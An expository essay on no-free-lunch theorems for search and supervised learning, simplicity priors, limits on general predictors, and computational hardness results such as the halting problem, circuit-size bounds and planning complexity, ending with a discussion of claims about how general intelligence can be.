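To justify a method, you have to say which regularities the problems have. Knowing that the distribution is uneven isn't enough. Suppose you know that the values at the three points either never fall or never rise, but not which. Suppose also that both directions are equally likely, and so are the four functions that fit each direction. Then 001 and 100 have the same probability, and R and L tie again, each succeeding with probability 5/8. Evaluating points 1 and 3 is better, because it fails only on 000 and so succeeds with probability 6/8. The regularity helps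 only a method that uses it. Wolpert proves a related theorem, that all methods also perform equally well when averaged over all possible distributions P(*f*) instead of all functions.

### When the equality holds

All methods can also tie when the average covers only some functions. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed which sets of functions produce this tie, a result that Igel and Toussaint call the sharpened theorem in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. When every function in a set is equally likely, all methods perform equally by every measure if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*, meaning that shuffling any function's values among the points always gives a function in the set.

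The set {001, 010, 100} is closed under permutation, and any method that evaluates two of the three points finds the 1 in two cases out of three. The non-decreasing functions are not closed, because shuffling 001 can produce 010. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) explains why clever search has no advantage on a closed set. Even if you know how many of the remaining points have each value, every arrangement of those values is equally likely.

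Igel and Toussaint extended the result to functions with unequal probabilities. All methods still tie if, and only if, any two functions that contain the same values in a different order are equally likely. In the example, 001, 010 and 100 must be equally likely, as must 011, 101 and 110, but 000 and 111 can have any probability. Even if 000 occurred 90% of the time, the condition could still hold, and every method would fail equally often.

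Very few sets of functions are closed under permutation. With three points and two values, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets are. With ten points and two values, Igel and Toussaint's formula gives 2,047 closed sets out of about 1.8 × 10<sup>308</sup>. These counts are limited evidence about problems met in practice, because nobody picks problems by drawing a set of functions at random. Igel and Toussaint therefore also considered sets defined by some regularity. For example, a set is not closed if neighbouring points can never differ in value by as much as the highest and lowest values do. *Optimization of Sums of Bivariate Functions* (2025) gives another example, functions of six binary variables that are sums of terms involving only two variables each. This set is not closed because shuffling the 64 possible inputs can produce a function that no such sum can represent.

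When a set is not closed, some method beats another by some measure, but the difference may be small, or the measure may be one that nobody cares about. The theorem doesn't show how much the regularities of real problems help.

The theorem also requires *X* and *Y* to be finite. *From Performance to Understanding* (2025) argues that the theorem cannot apply to continuous optimisation, because no class of continuous functions can meet its assumptions. Wolpert and Macready point out, however, that a digital computer stores every value in a fixed number of bits, so any search it runs is over a finite set.

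### Learning from examples

In *supervised learning*, the learner receives inputs with their correct labels and has to predict the labels of other inputs. Wolpert's theorem for this setting concerns only *off-training-set error*, the error on inputs that were not in the training data. A learner cannot reduce this error just by memorising the examples.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorem with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Each kind is either tasty or not, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 ways to label all eight. If the learner knows the labels of six kinds, four of the 256 labellings remain possible, because each of the other two kinds could be tasty or not. Whatever the learner predicts for those two kinds, it is right about both under one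 labelling, right about one under two labellings, and wrong about both under the last. Its average error over the four labellings is 1/2, the same as guessing by tossing a coin.

The same counting works for any finite number of inputs and labels. If there are *n* inputs and *k* labels, and the learner has seen the labels of *m* inputs, *k*<sup>*n*−*m*</sup> functions fit the data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) shows that for any unseen input, each label is correct under exactly *k*<sup>*n*−*m*−1</sup> of these functions, or one in *k*.

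Labels can also involve chance, since two bowls of the same kind might taste different. For two labels, Sterkenburg and Grünwald state the general theorem as

E<sub>D∼U, S∼D<sup>m</sup></sub> [L<sub>D∖S</sub>(A(S))] = 1/2

Here D is the process that generates inputs and labels, and U is the uniform distribution over all such processes. S is a training set of *m* examples from D, and A(S) is the predictor that learning algorithm A produces from S. L<sub>D∖S</sub> is that predictor's error rate on examples outside S, and E is the average over processes and training sets. The equation holds for every learning algorithm as long as *m* is smaller than the number of possible inputs.

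Sterkenburg and Grünwald assign a loss of 1 to a wrong label and 0 to a right one, and note that the theorem can fail for other ways of measuring loss. Suppose the labels are 0 and 1 and the loss is the square of the difference between the prediction and the label. A learner that always predicts 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 every time. One that always predicts 0 has a loss of either 0 or 1 each time, which averages 0.5 over all functions. Predicting 0.5 is then better on average than choosing either label, even without any assumption about which functions are likely.

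### Anti-cross-validation

One of Wolpert's examples concerns *cross-validation*, a standard way of choosing between learning algorithms. A researcher sets aside part of the training data, trains each candidate algorithm on the rest, and measures its errors on the part set aside. After repeating this with other parts, she picks the candidate with the lowest error and trains it on all the data. Wolpert imagines a second researcher who uses what he calls *anti-cross-validation*, following the same procedure but picking the candidate with the highest error.

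If the list of candidates is fixed, each scientist's entire procedure is a rule for turning training data into predictions. Each procedure is therefore a learning algorithm, and the theorem applies to both. Suppose the candidates in the oatmeal example are "always tasty" and "never tasty", and five of the six known kinds are tasty. Cross-validation picks "always tasty" and anti-cross-validation picks "never tasty". Both predictors have an average error of 1/2 across the four possible labellings of the other two kinds.

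Wolpert acknowledges that functions on which anti-cross-validation wins are difficult to construct, and that a scientist who would prefer it is hard to imagine. He concludes that scientists' trust in cross-validation must rest on an assumption about P(*f*) that nobody has managed to express mathematically.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the idea that cross-validation and anti-cross-validation are equally justified. They argue that a uniform distribution over all functions already assumes that learning is impossible, because however many bowls you taste, the next kind is still equally likely to be tasty or not. They also give a guarantee for cross-validation that holds for any distribution, provided that the training examples and later test cases are drawn independently from the same source. In a simple version, a researcher trains *c* candidates on half of *n* examples, tests them on the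 other half, and picks the one with the lowest error. Its expected error is at most that of the best candidate plus √(ln *c* / *n*). With 10 candidates and 10,000 examples, the added term is about 1.5 percentage points. The expected error of anti-cross-validation is similarly close to that of the worst candidate.

This guarantee doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem. When there are many possible inputs and the average weights all functions equally, the best and worst candidates both have error rates close to 1/2, so choosing well gains almost nothing.

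Wolpert objects that guarantees of this type cover errors on all inputs, including those in the training data, and that they treat the unknown function as fixed while averaging over training sets, whereas a researcher knows her data but not the function. The first objection seems to matter little in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald calculate that with 40 yes-or-no features, equally likely inputs and fewer than a million examples, the expected error rates on all inputs and on unseen inputs differ by less than about one in a million. The second objection is sound, but it doesn't make the two procedures equally good. If the guarantee's conditions hold, anti-cross-validation can do better on average only when the candidates are almost equally good, so its advantage can only be small, but it can also do much worse.

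This asymmetry is compatible with an equal overall average because many small wins can offset a few large losses. Wolpert and Macready describe the same possibility for search methods, and Wolpert suggests that it might eventually explain why cross-validation is the better choice. Whether any candidate is good still depends on whether its inductive biases suit the problem.

### No universal learner

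Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, give a version of the theorem that concerns the worst case for each learner. The task is to give each input one of two labels. Take any learning algorithm A and any number of training examples *m* that is less than half the number of possible inputs. Then there is a distribution D of labelled inputs, and a predictor *f*, such that

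L<sub>D</sub>(*f*) = 0 and P<sub>S∼D<sup>m</sup></sub> [L<sub>D</sub>(A(S)) > 1/8] ≥ 1/7

L<sub>D</sub> is the error rate on inputs drawn from D, including any that were in the training data. So a perfect predictor exists, but with probability at least 1/7, the algorithm's training examples lead it to a predictor that is wrong more than an eighth of the time. Hirata (2026), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, wrote out the proof in a form a computer can check.

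The proof starts with 2*m* equally likely inputs and every possible way of labelling them. The training data cover at most half of the inputs. Averaged over all the labellings, the algorithm is wrong on half of the inputs it hasn't seen, and therefore on at least a quarter of all 2*m*. So for at least one labelling, the expected error rate is at least 1/4. For that labelling, let *p* be the probability that the error rate is above 1/8. The expected error rate can't be more than *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 1/8, and this reaches 1/4 only if *p* is at least 1/7. The constants 1/8 and 1/7 aren't special, and a similar proof in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) uses 1/10 for both.

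With 20 yes-or-no features there are 1,048,576 possible inputs, so the theorem covers any training set of up to 524,287 examples. The proof relies on inputs that are spread out evenly, but *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) shows that far fewer examples can be enough when the distribution is concentrated on a small part of the input space. It measures concentration by Rényi entropy, which is low when a few inputs account for most of the probability, and proves a modified no-free-lunch theorem for such cases.

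Some other algorithm always succeeds where A fails, such as one that ignores the data and always outputs *f*. So no single learner can do well on every task that some learner can do. This limits how general a learner can be, but it doesn't make all learners equally general. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe results by the philosopher Gordon Belot about computable methods for predicting the next digit in an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. For each method, there is another that performs well on every sequence where the first one does, and on some others too, so none of them is the most general.

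### What the theorems do not measure

Wolpert and Macready compare search methods only by the values they find in a given number of evaluations. They explicitly exclude running time and do not account for the computer that runs the search. Two programs that evaluate the same points in the same order therefore count as equal, even if one takes a second to choose each point and the other takes a year.

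Converting a count of evaluations into time requires knowing how long each evaluation takes. Igel and Toussaint give a formula for the average number of evaluations needed to find a best point, over all functions that have *n* best points among |*X*| points. For any method that never evaluates the same point twice, the average is (|*X*| + 1) / (*n* + 1). With a million points and one best point, this is about 500,000 evaluations, and with a thousand best points it is about 1,000. Half a million evaluations might take less than a second if each is a simple sum, or centuries if each is a laboratory experiment.

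Repeated evaluations don't count either. In the eight-function example, a method that evaluated point 3 twice would find a 1 on only four functions, fewer than any method that evaluates two different points would. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that search methods that revisit points, as many real ones do, don't meet the conditions for a tie. Such a method therefore does better on average over all functions if it keeps a record of the points it has visited, although the record takes memory and time that the theorem doesn't count.

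The theorem also leaves out methods that use a problem's internal structure. Wolpert and Macready exclude branch and bound, for example, because it relies on the costs of partial solutions. A program using this technique to find the shortest round trip can abandon a partial route as soon as it is longer than the best complete trip found so far. This rules out every trip that begins with that route, without evaluating any of them.

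The learning theorems likewise concern the number of training examples, not the time it takes to learn from them. No-free-lunch results therefore can't show on their own that no system performs every computational task with an efficient running time. They show that without assumptions suited to the problem, no method can get more than another out of the same number of evaluations or examples. Limits on running time come from computational complexity theory, which Wolpert and Macready describe as complementary to their approach.

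## Why learning works in a structured world

The no-free-lunch theorems average over all possible functions, and almost all of those functions are patternless. Nobody can learn patternless functions from examples, so a learner loses nothing by doing badly on them. One learner can therefore do well on many real problems if those problems have patterns of the kind its inductive bias favours.

### How rare patterns are

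If the inputs are listed in a fixed order, a function with yes-or-no values can be written as a string of bits, one for each input. The Kolmogorov complexity of that string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. This length is low if the function has a pattern. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) compares a string of a million 1s, which can be described in three words, with the record of a million coin tosses, which would probably need a description about a million bits long.

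Strings of the first kind are extremely rare. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> strings of *n* bits, but only 2<sup>*n*−9</sup> − 1 programs, which are also strings of bits, are *n* − 10 bits long or shorter. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 512 has a program that saves 10 bits or more. For a saving of 100 bits, the proportion is below one in 10<sup>29</sup>. These limits are the same in every programming language. For a function with a million inputs, 10 bits is only a thousandth of one per cent of the full description, and more than 99.8% of functions can't be shortened by even that much.

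### Betting on short programs

If all functions were equally likely, a thousand years of blue skies would be no reason to expect a blue sky rather than a green one tomorrow. Lattimore and Hutter use this example to argue for different weights, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. Imagine feeding a universal computer a program written by tossing a coin for each bit. The *Solomonoff prior* of a string *x* is the probability that the computer's output begins with *x*:

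M(*x*) = Σ<sub>p</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(p)</sup>

The sum covers every program *p* that prints *x*, possibly followed by more output, and ℓ(*p*) is the number of bits the computer reads before it has printed *x*. The coin produces a particular 20-bit program about once in a million attempts and a particular 40-bit program about once in a trillion. Strings with short programs therefore get most of the weight, but every string gets some.

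With this prior, some learners do better than others. Lattimore and Hutter consider a learner that has seen the labels of all but a few inputs. If every label so far is 1, it predicts 1 for the rest. Otherwise, it gives whichever constant answer is better on average, so it does no worse than a coin toss. The function that is 1 everywhere has such a short program that its probability stays above a fixed positive value however many inputs there are. The learner's overall error is therefore below 1/2 when there are enough inputs. Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak" because the error might be only slightly below 1/2.

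They also bound the error rate of a learner that always picks the simplest function consistent with its training data. Suppose the learner sees the correct labels of a small, randomly chosen fraction θ of *n* inputs, and the inputs are simple to list. Its error rate on the rest is less than roughly 2*K*/(*n*θ), where *K* is the complexity of the true function in bits. If that function takes 500 bits to describe and the learner sees 100,000 labels, the error rate is at most about 1%, plus perhaps another 1% for constants that depend on the reference machine.

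The examples have to be varied. Take the sixteen strings from 0000 to 1111, and label each with its first bit. A learner that sees only the first eight strings finds that every label is 0. The simplest function that fits is 0 everywhere, which is wrong for all eight remaining strings. If a coin toss decides which strings the learner sees, it will very probably find the right rule. (Sixteen inputs are really too few for this argument, because the choice of reference machine can then affect which function is simplest.)

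No computer can run this learner, because no program can find the shortest program for every string. Lattimore and Hutter suggest ordinary compression software as an approximation.

### Simple functions that are hard to search

The same prior helps search much less than it helps learning. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) prove in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* that some search methods beat others under this prior once the search space is large enough. They also prove that for every method, the average number of evaluations needed to find a maximum still grows in proportion to the number of points in the space.

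The trouble comes from functions that are 0 everywhere except at one point. With a million points, describing such a function takes about 20 bits for the point's position, plus a fixed amount to explain the format, while a random yes-or-no function takes about a million bits. Together, these needle-in-a-haystack functions keep at least a fixed share *c* of the total probability, however large the search space. Because a 0 rules out only the point checked, any method must check about half the points on average to find the needle. The average number of checks across all functions is therefore at least *c*(|*X*| + 1)/2, where |*X*| is the number of points.

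The same functions are simple and easy for a learner to predict, even though they are hard to search. A learner that predicts 0 everywhere is wrong at only one point, but a searcher has to find exactly that point.

This limit matters more in theory than in practice, because the constant may be tiny. In a related bound for methods that a computer can run, Everitt and colleagues put the constant at around 2<sup>−100</sup> for a method with a 100-bit description. With a million points, such a bound rules out nothing. Still, the limit shows that a preference for simplicity is not enough to guarantee fast search as problems grow.

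### Tests on data and neural networks

Whether real problems are simple in this sense is an empirical question. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) first compressed datasets with a standard program. A collection of Amazon reviews shrank to 393.2 megabytes, including the software needed to unpack it. After random shuffling, the same data took 836.7 megabytes. For a collection of recorded speech, the figures were 8.36 and 9.69 gigabytes. Much of the files' compressibility therefore came from the order of their contents.

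Labels can be compressed too, using a trained classifier. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability *q*, a suitable code can record that label in about −log<sub>2</sub> *q* bits. Suppose there are 10,000 yes-or-no labels and the classifier gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 each time. The labels then take about 1,520 bits instead of 10,000, which saves space overall if the classifier itself takes fewer than about 8,000 bits to describe. Goldblum and colleagues achieved such savings on most of the tabular datasets they tried and on two sets of labelled photographs. They also proved that no classifier is likely to do much better than guessing on random labels unless its own description is about as long as the list of labels.

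A network designed for one kind of data can also work on another. In one experiment, researchers took tables on subjects such as airline delays, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per entry, and trained a network designed for photographs to predict the row's category. Neighbouring pixels in these images were not related as they are in photographs, so the network's bias towards local visual patterns did not help. It still performed well, and the degree to which the trained network could be compressed was enough to guarantee most of its accuracy.

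Other experiments tested whether language models assign higher probabilities to simpler sequences. They used number sequences generated from short arithmetic expressions, such as (2 + *i*) × *i*, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15, .... The probability that OpenAI's GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest expression for it. The largest version gave simple sequences higher probabilities than a much smaller one did.

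GPT-3 had been trained on a vast amount of text, so the team also tested untrained versions of the older GPT-2. When these models generated ten-symbol sequences, repetitive ones appeared much more often than chance would produce. The effect was tiny for 100-symbol sequences, which had an average complexity of about 98.0, compared with 98.36 for random sequences. With 100,000 sequences from each source, this gap was too consistent to be chance, but the trained models averaged much lower, between 46 and 61. In the 100-symbol test, nearly all of the preference for simplicity came from training on text rather than from the network's design.

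The last experiment was about the common advice to use small networks for small datasets and large networks for large ones. Goldblum and colleagues mixed the outputs of a small image classifier, GoogLeNet, with those of a larger one, either ViT-B/16 or Swin-B. They penalised reliance on the larger network, so the mixture would use it only if the smaller one fitted the data badly. The two CIFAR datasets are much smaller than ImageNet.

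| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Swin-B | 74.7% | 64.2% | 83.6% |
| GoogLeNet + ViT-B/16 | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |
| GoogLeNet + Swin-B | 93.8% | 75.4% | 83.2% |

The mixtures came close to the better of their two components on every dataset, although the one with ViT-B/16 lost about three points on CIFAR-100. Each mixture has to run both networks, so it needs more computation than either one alone. The networks were also trained separately for each dataset, so the table is evidence for a general learning method rather than for one trained model that can do everything.

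Goldblum and colleagues describe several of these experiments as proofs of concept and accept that no proof could cover all real data. Researchers also tend to collect data where they expect a pattern, so published datasets may be more orderly than problems in general. A task with low complexity can still be hard for a given network. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, do a limited amount of computation for each input, so they cannot carry out many algorithms that are short to write down.

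### An assumption all the same

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in discussions of inductive bias. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) go further and call the assumption behind the theorems misguided, even absurd, for real situations. They hold that general learning is possible if the world has some structure, even if nobody specifies which kind.

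Wolpert replies that he uses the uniform distribution as a tool for comparing methods and never recommended it. He also denies that Lattimore and Hutter have refuted the theorems. They assume a prior that favours short programs and show that some algorithms do better than others under it, as the theorems would lead one to expect. Lattimore and Hutter accept that an uneven distribution does not by itself favour any particular method.

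Wolpert's logic is right, but the assumption he identifies is mild. The Solomonoff prior gives some weight to every pattern that a program can produce, so enough data can correct an initial preference for the wrong one. The amount of data needed depends on the choice of reference machine, which was also a problem for Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. Lattimore and Hutter expect the influence of this choice to fade beyond about a thousand inputs if the machine is "natural". The compression experiments support the assumption for data already gathered. Extending it to the next dataset is itself a prediction from past cases, so using the experiments to justify such predictions would be circular.

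Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the demand for a general assumption about the world. In their view, the theorems apply to learners whose only input is data, and such learners must have a built-in bias. Many standard methods also need a *model*, a set of candidate rules that the user chooses for the problem. These methods can offer a guarantee relative to that model. If a researcher supplies only straight-line rules, the method will come close to the best straight line, but even that line may fit poorly. She has to defend her choice of model for this problem, but she does not have to show that the world in general is structured in a way that makes learning possible.

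One guarantee that Goldblum and colleagues use shows how this works when the model includes every rule a program can express. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule *h* satisfies

R(*h*) ≤ R̂(*h*) + √[(K(*h*) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*]

R(*h*) is the rule's error rate on new cases, R̂(*h*) is its error rate on *n* training examples, and K(*h*) is the length in bits of its shortest program, in a language where no program is the beginning of another. With 100,000 examples and 99% confidence, the added term is about 2 percentage points for a 100-bit rule and about 19 for a 10,000-bit rule. The guarantee holds in any world, provided the training examples and the new cases are drawn independently from the same source. In a patternless world it is useless, because every short rule has a training error close to that of guessing.

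Sterkenburg and Grünwald's answer works well for a researcher with one problem. It helps less with a system that must handle many kinds of task without anyone choosing a model for each one. Such a system needs either a very broad model from the start or a way to choose models itself, and either way it is again a learner with a built-in bias.

### What breadth costs a predictor

Solomonoff's method of prediction is as general as one could reasonably ask, since it can learn any sequence that a program can print, but no computer can run it. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asked whether a simple method that computers can run might be almost as general.

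His predictors receive a sequence one bit at a time and guess the next bit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however late, and it may use unlimited time and memory. Under this definition, a simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 can learn a sequence that starts with a billion random bits and continues with 0s forever.

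Every predictor also has a sequence on which it gets every bit wrong. Each bit of this sequence is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the earlier bits. If the predictor first guesses 0 and then always repeats the last bit it saw, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Many other predictors can learn this alternation, but each fails on a sequence of its own. A program can generate a predictor's sequence using the predictor and a few instructions for flipping bits, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor.

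Now suppose a predictor *p* learns every sequence of complexity *n* or less. The sequence that defeats it must be more complex than *n*, and *p* can be simpler than that sequence by at most a constant *c*. So

K(*p*) > *n* − *c*

A predictor that can learn everything a million-bit program can print must itself take almost a million bits to describe, if not more.

Legg also shows that little more than *n* bits is enough. His predictor stores a single number, *h*, which is how many programs of up to *n* bits print forever. To predict the next bit, it runs every program of up to *n* bits in parallel until *h* of them have printed far enough to include that bit, then follows the first one that matches the sequence so far. Storing *h* takes about *n* bits. The predictor cannot compute *h* because no general method can determine which programs will keep printing.

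*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) compares predictors' successes and failures without assigning probabilities to the data sequences. If the sequences need not be generated by a program, any predictor learns only countably many of them (no more than could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on) and fails on a larger infinity of others. Belot also quotes the philosopher Hilary Putnam, whose argument shows why no learning machine is the most general. Given a sequence that a machine fails to learn, one can build a better machine that predicts this sequence for as long as the data match it and otherwise makes the original machine's guesses.

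Legg proves that for large enough *n*, no consistent formal system can prove that any particular program learns to predict every sequence up to complexity *n*. If such a proof existed, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one, then print the predictor it describes. The search program would then be a short description of that predictor, which is impossible because a predictor this powerful has no short description. Legg estimates that this limit is around *n* = 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine.

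A predictor needs to be long only to learn sequences that are hopelessly slow to compute. One fixed, short predictor can learn every sequence whose first *n* bits take fewer than 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps to produce, once *n* is large enough. After *n* bits, it runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2<sup>*n*+1</sup> steps each and predicts the next bit from the first program whose output matches the bits so far. This predictor is simple and very general, but extremely slow. After only 50 bits, it needs about 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> steps to make its next guess, or some 160 trillion years at a billion steps per second. A faster predictor must fail on some of the sequences this one can learn, because flipping each of its guesses produces a sequence that defeats it and takes hardly longer to compute than the guesses themselves.

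## What no computer can do efficiently

The trick of defeating a predictor by flipping its guesses also works against other programs. Mathematicians have used it to prove that no computer can perform certain tasks at all, and that others take a very long time by any method. Unlike the no-free-lunch theorems, which average over possible problems, each of these proofs concerns a single task.

### The halting problem

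Some programs finish and others run forever. Suppose a program called HALTS could take the text of any program, together with an input, and always determine correctly whether that program would finish on that input. A programmer could then write a second program, CONTRARY, that takes the text of a program *p* and uses HALTS to check whether *p* finishes when given its own text as input. If *p* would finish, CONTRARY loops forever, and if *p* would run forever, CONTRARY stops at once.

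Suppose a program called HALTS could always determine whether a given program will finish on a given input. A second program, CONTRARY, could then take any program's text, use HALTS to check whether that program finishes when given its own text, and do the opposite. When CONTRARY is given its own text, it loops forever if HALTS predicts that it will finish, and stops if HALTS predicts that it won't. HALTS is wrong either way, so no such program can exist. The argument goes back to Turing's 1936 paper, though the name *halting problem* dates from the 1950s. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial question about what programs do, so no program can check every other program for correctness.

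The proof rules out a method that works for every program, but many individual cases are easy. A tool called T2, for example, has proved that certain routines in Windows device drivers always finish. Real computers have finite memory, so a program left to run must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. The halting problem is therefore computable for real machines, since one could in principle wait to see which happens. But a machine with a million two-state parts has 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible states, a number about 301,000 digits long, so waiting could take hopelessly long.

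### Tasks that outlast any time limit

The same argument, with a time limit added, gives tasks that computers can perform but only slowly. The limit is *f*(*n*) steps for inputs of length *n*. The task is to take the text of a program *p* and answer "no" if *p* answers "yes" within *f*(*n*) steps when run on its own text, and "yes" otherwise.

Any program that always answers within the limit will be wrong when given its own text, because the right answer is then the opposite of the one it gives. A slower program can perform the task by simulating *p*, counting the steps, and stopping at the limit. On a Turing machine with several tapes, this takes about *f*(*n*) × log *f*(*n*) steps.

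This is the *time hierarchy theorem*, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved in 1965. If the limit is 2<sup>*n*</sup>, no polynomial-time program can perform the task. For example, a program that takes *n*³ steps exceeds the limit only when *n* is below 10, and adding comments to its text can make *n* as large as necessary. The proof doesn't rely on any unproven assumptions, and it works for almost any limit, including 2 to the power 2<sup>*n*</sup>. It also applies to polynomial limits, so some problems can be solved in *n*<sup>5000</sup> steps but not in *n*<sup>4999</sup>.

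The theorem also has consequences for more natural tasks than the one about programs that contradict themselves. For example, deciding who wins from a given position in chess, generalised to an *n* × *n* board, provably takes exponential time. This doesn't limit Stockfish, because the ordinary board has a fixed size.

### Most functions need enormous circuits

A rule that accepts or rejects a form based on its answers to 20 yes-or-no questions is a function with 20 input bits and one output bit. In 1949 Claude Shannon proved, by counting, that most functions of this kind need very large circuits. *The Hardest Functions and How to Find Them* (Williams, 2018) gives a version of the proof.

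A circuit is a network of gates, each of which turns two bits into one. There are 16 types of gate, so it takes 4 bits to specify the type. Each of the gate's two wires comes from one of the *n* inputs or one of the *s* gates, and specifying which takes about log<sub>2</sub>(*n* + *s*) bits. A whole circuit therefore takes about

*s*(4 + 2 log<sub>2</sub>(*n* + *s*)) bits

to describe. A function takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> bits to write out, one for each possible input. For 20 inputs that is 1,048,576 bits, while a circuit of 30,000 gates takes only about 1,012,000. The circuit descriptions are some 36,000 bits too short to cover all the functions, so at most about one function in 2<sup>36,000</sup> has a circuit that small. The two lengths become equal at about 31,000 gates.

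Frandsen and Miltersen (2005), in *Reviewing Bounds on the Circuit Size of the Hardest Functions*, get a stronger lower bound on circuit size by describing each circuit more compactly. They turn the circuit into a list of instructions for a machine that keeps intermediate results in a stack, so they need to specify only about one wire per gate instead of two. Fewer functions can have such short descriptions, so most functions must need more gates.

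| Inputs | Bits to write out the function | Gates that most functions need, by the simple count | By Frandsen and Miltersen's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | About 60 | About 75 |
| 20 | About 1 million | About 31,000 | About 47,000 |
| 40 | About 1.1 trillion | About 15 billion | About 26 billion |
| 100 | About 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> | About 7 × 10<sup>27</sup> | About 1.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> |

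The hardest functions don't need many more gates than this. Frandsen and Miltersen show that about 2<sup>*n*</sup>/*n* gates are enough for any function when *n* is large.

A computer could also store a 20-input function as a table, which takes only 128 kilobytes, and look up each answer. But the table doubles in size with each extra input, so it takes about 137 gigabytes for 40 inputs and would be too large to store for 100.

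Counting shows that a function picked at random is almost certainly hard, but it doesn't prove that any particular function is. According to Williams, the best lower bound for any explicit function in 2018 was only about 3.01*n* gates, where *n* is the number of inputs. For 1,000 inputs, that is about 3,000 gates, while most functions of that size need around 10<sup>298</sup>.

### A million nerve fibres

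Yann LeCun has used this kind of count in what he calls a "quasi-mathematical" argument that human intelligence is not general. In AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, a set of interview clips, he treats the signal from the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres, as a million bits.

There are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible signals, or about 10<sup>301,030</sup>. By the simple count, most functions that give a yes-or-no answer to each signal need about 5 × 10<sup>301,023</sup> gates, while the observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. On the generous assumption that a brain has 10<sup>15</sup> connections and each takes 100 bits to describe, brains could differ in at most 2 to the power 10<sup>17</sup> ways, but there are 2 to the power 10<sup>301,030</sup> functions. In a later paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder,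 LeCun and colleagues (2026) write that people can represent only "an infinitesimal fraction" of the possible functions.

The calculation is correct, but it applies to any system that anyone could build. Even a computer that stored a bit on every atom in the universe would cover a negligible fraction of possible computational tasks. The calculation therefore rules out complete generality, but it doesn't show that people are narrow compared with some other possible system.

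Almost none of these functions matter to anyone. A typical one has no pattern, and nobody could write it down to ask for it. If a task must have a description that fits in a megabyte of text, there are at most about 2<sup>8,000,000</sup> tasks, far fewer than the number of ways brains could differ. Counting alone therefore doesn't show that any of the tasks people can describe are out of reach.

A short description doesn't make a task easy. The halting problem and chess on an *n* × *n* board can each be stated in a sentence. To find out whether efficiency is a serious obstacle to generality, one has to look at the problems people want to solve.

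### Planning

Goldfeder and colleagues point to planning, which they consider a large part of what people mean by being able to "do anything". They cite Tom Bylander's 1994 analysis of planning in STRIPS, a simple formal language. A STRIPS problem consists of facts that are true or false at the start, a goal, and a list of actions. Each action has conditions that must hold before it and facts it makes true or false. The General Problem Solver worked on very similar problems.

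With 100 facts, there are 2<sup>100</sup> possible situations, so a planner cannot search them all. Even the shortest plan can be extremely long. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The number of facts and actions in a STRIPS description grows only polynomially with the number of discs, but *n* discs need 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves. A short rule generates the moves, so this particular plan is easy to find, but carrying it out with 64 discs, at one move a second, would take about 585 billion years.

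In general, even deciding whether a plan exists is hard. Bylander proved that this problem is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning that an efficient method for it would yield an efficient method for every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Nearly all researchers believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that an agent does better to restrict the environments and goals it handles, so that it can exploit their structure. Bylander's result supports some restriction, because it covers planners that must solve every STRIPS problem, including the hardest. But it doesn't establish how narrow the restriction has to be. A planner that handled deliveries, timetables and building work could exploit the structure of each and still be general by most people's standards.

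### What nobody has proved about NP-hard problems

In the earlier problem, a computer must find a selection of values from a list that add up to a target. Checking a proposed selection only requires adding up its values, but trying every selection from a list of *n* values takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> attempts. The class *NP* contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and *P* contains those it can solve in polynomial time. A problem is *NP-hard* if an efficient method for solving it would give an efficient method for solving every problem in NP. The selection problem and the travelling salesman problem are both NP-hard.

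Most researchers believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that no efficient method solves all cases of any NP-hard problem. The time hierarchy theorem cannot settle the question, because it is about whether more running time allows more problems to be solved, not whether finding a solution is harder than checking one. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed in the 1990s that a broad family of proofs about circuits cannot settle it either, if sufficiently strong generators of random-looking functions exist.

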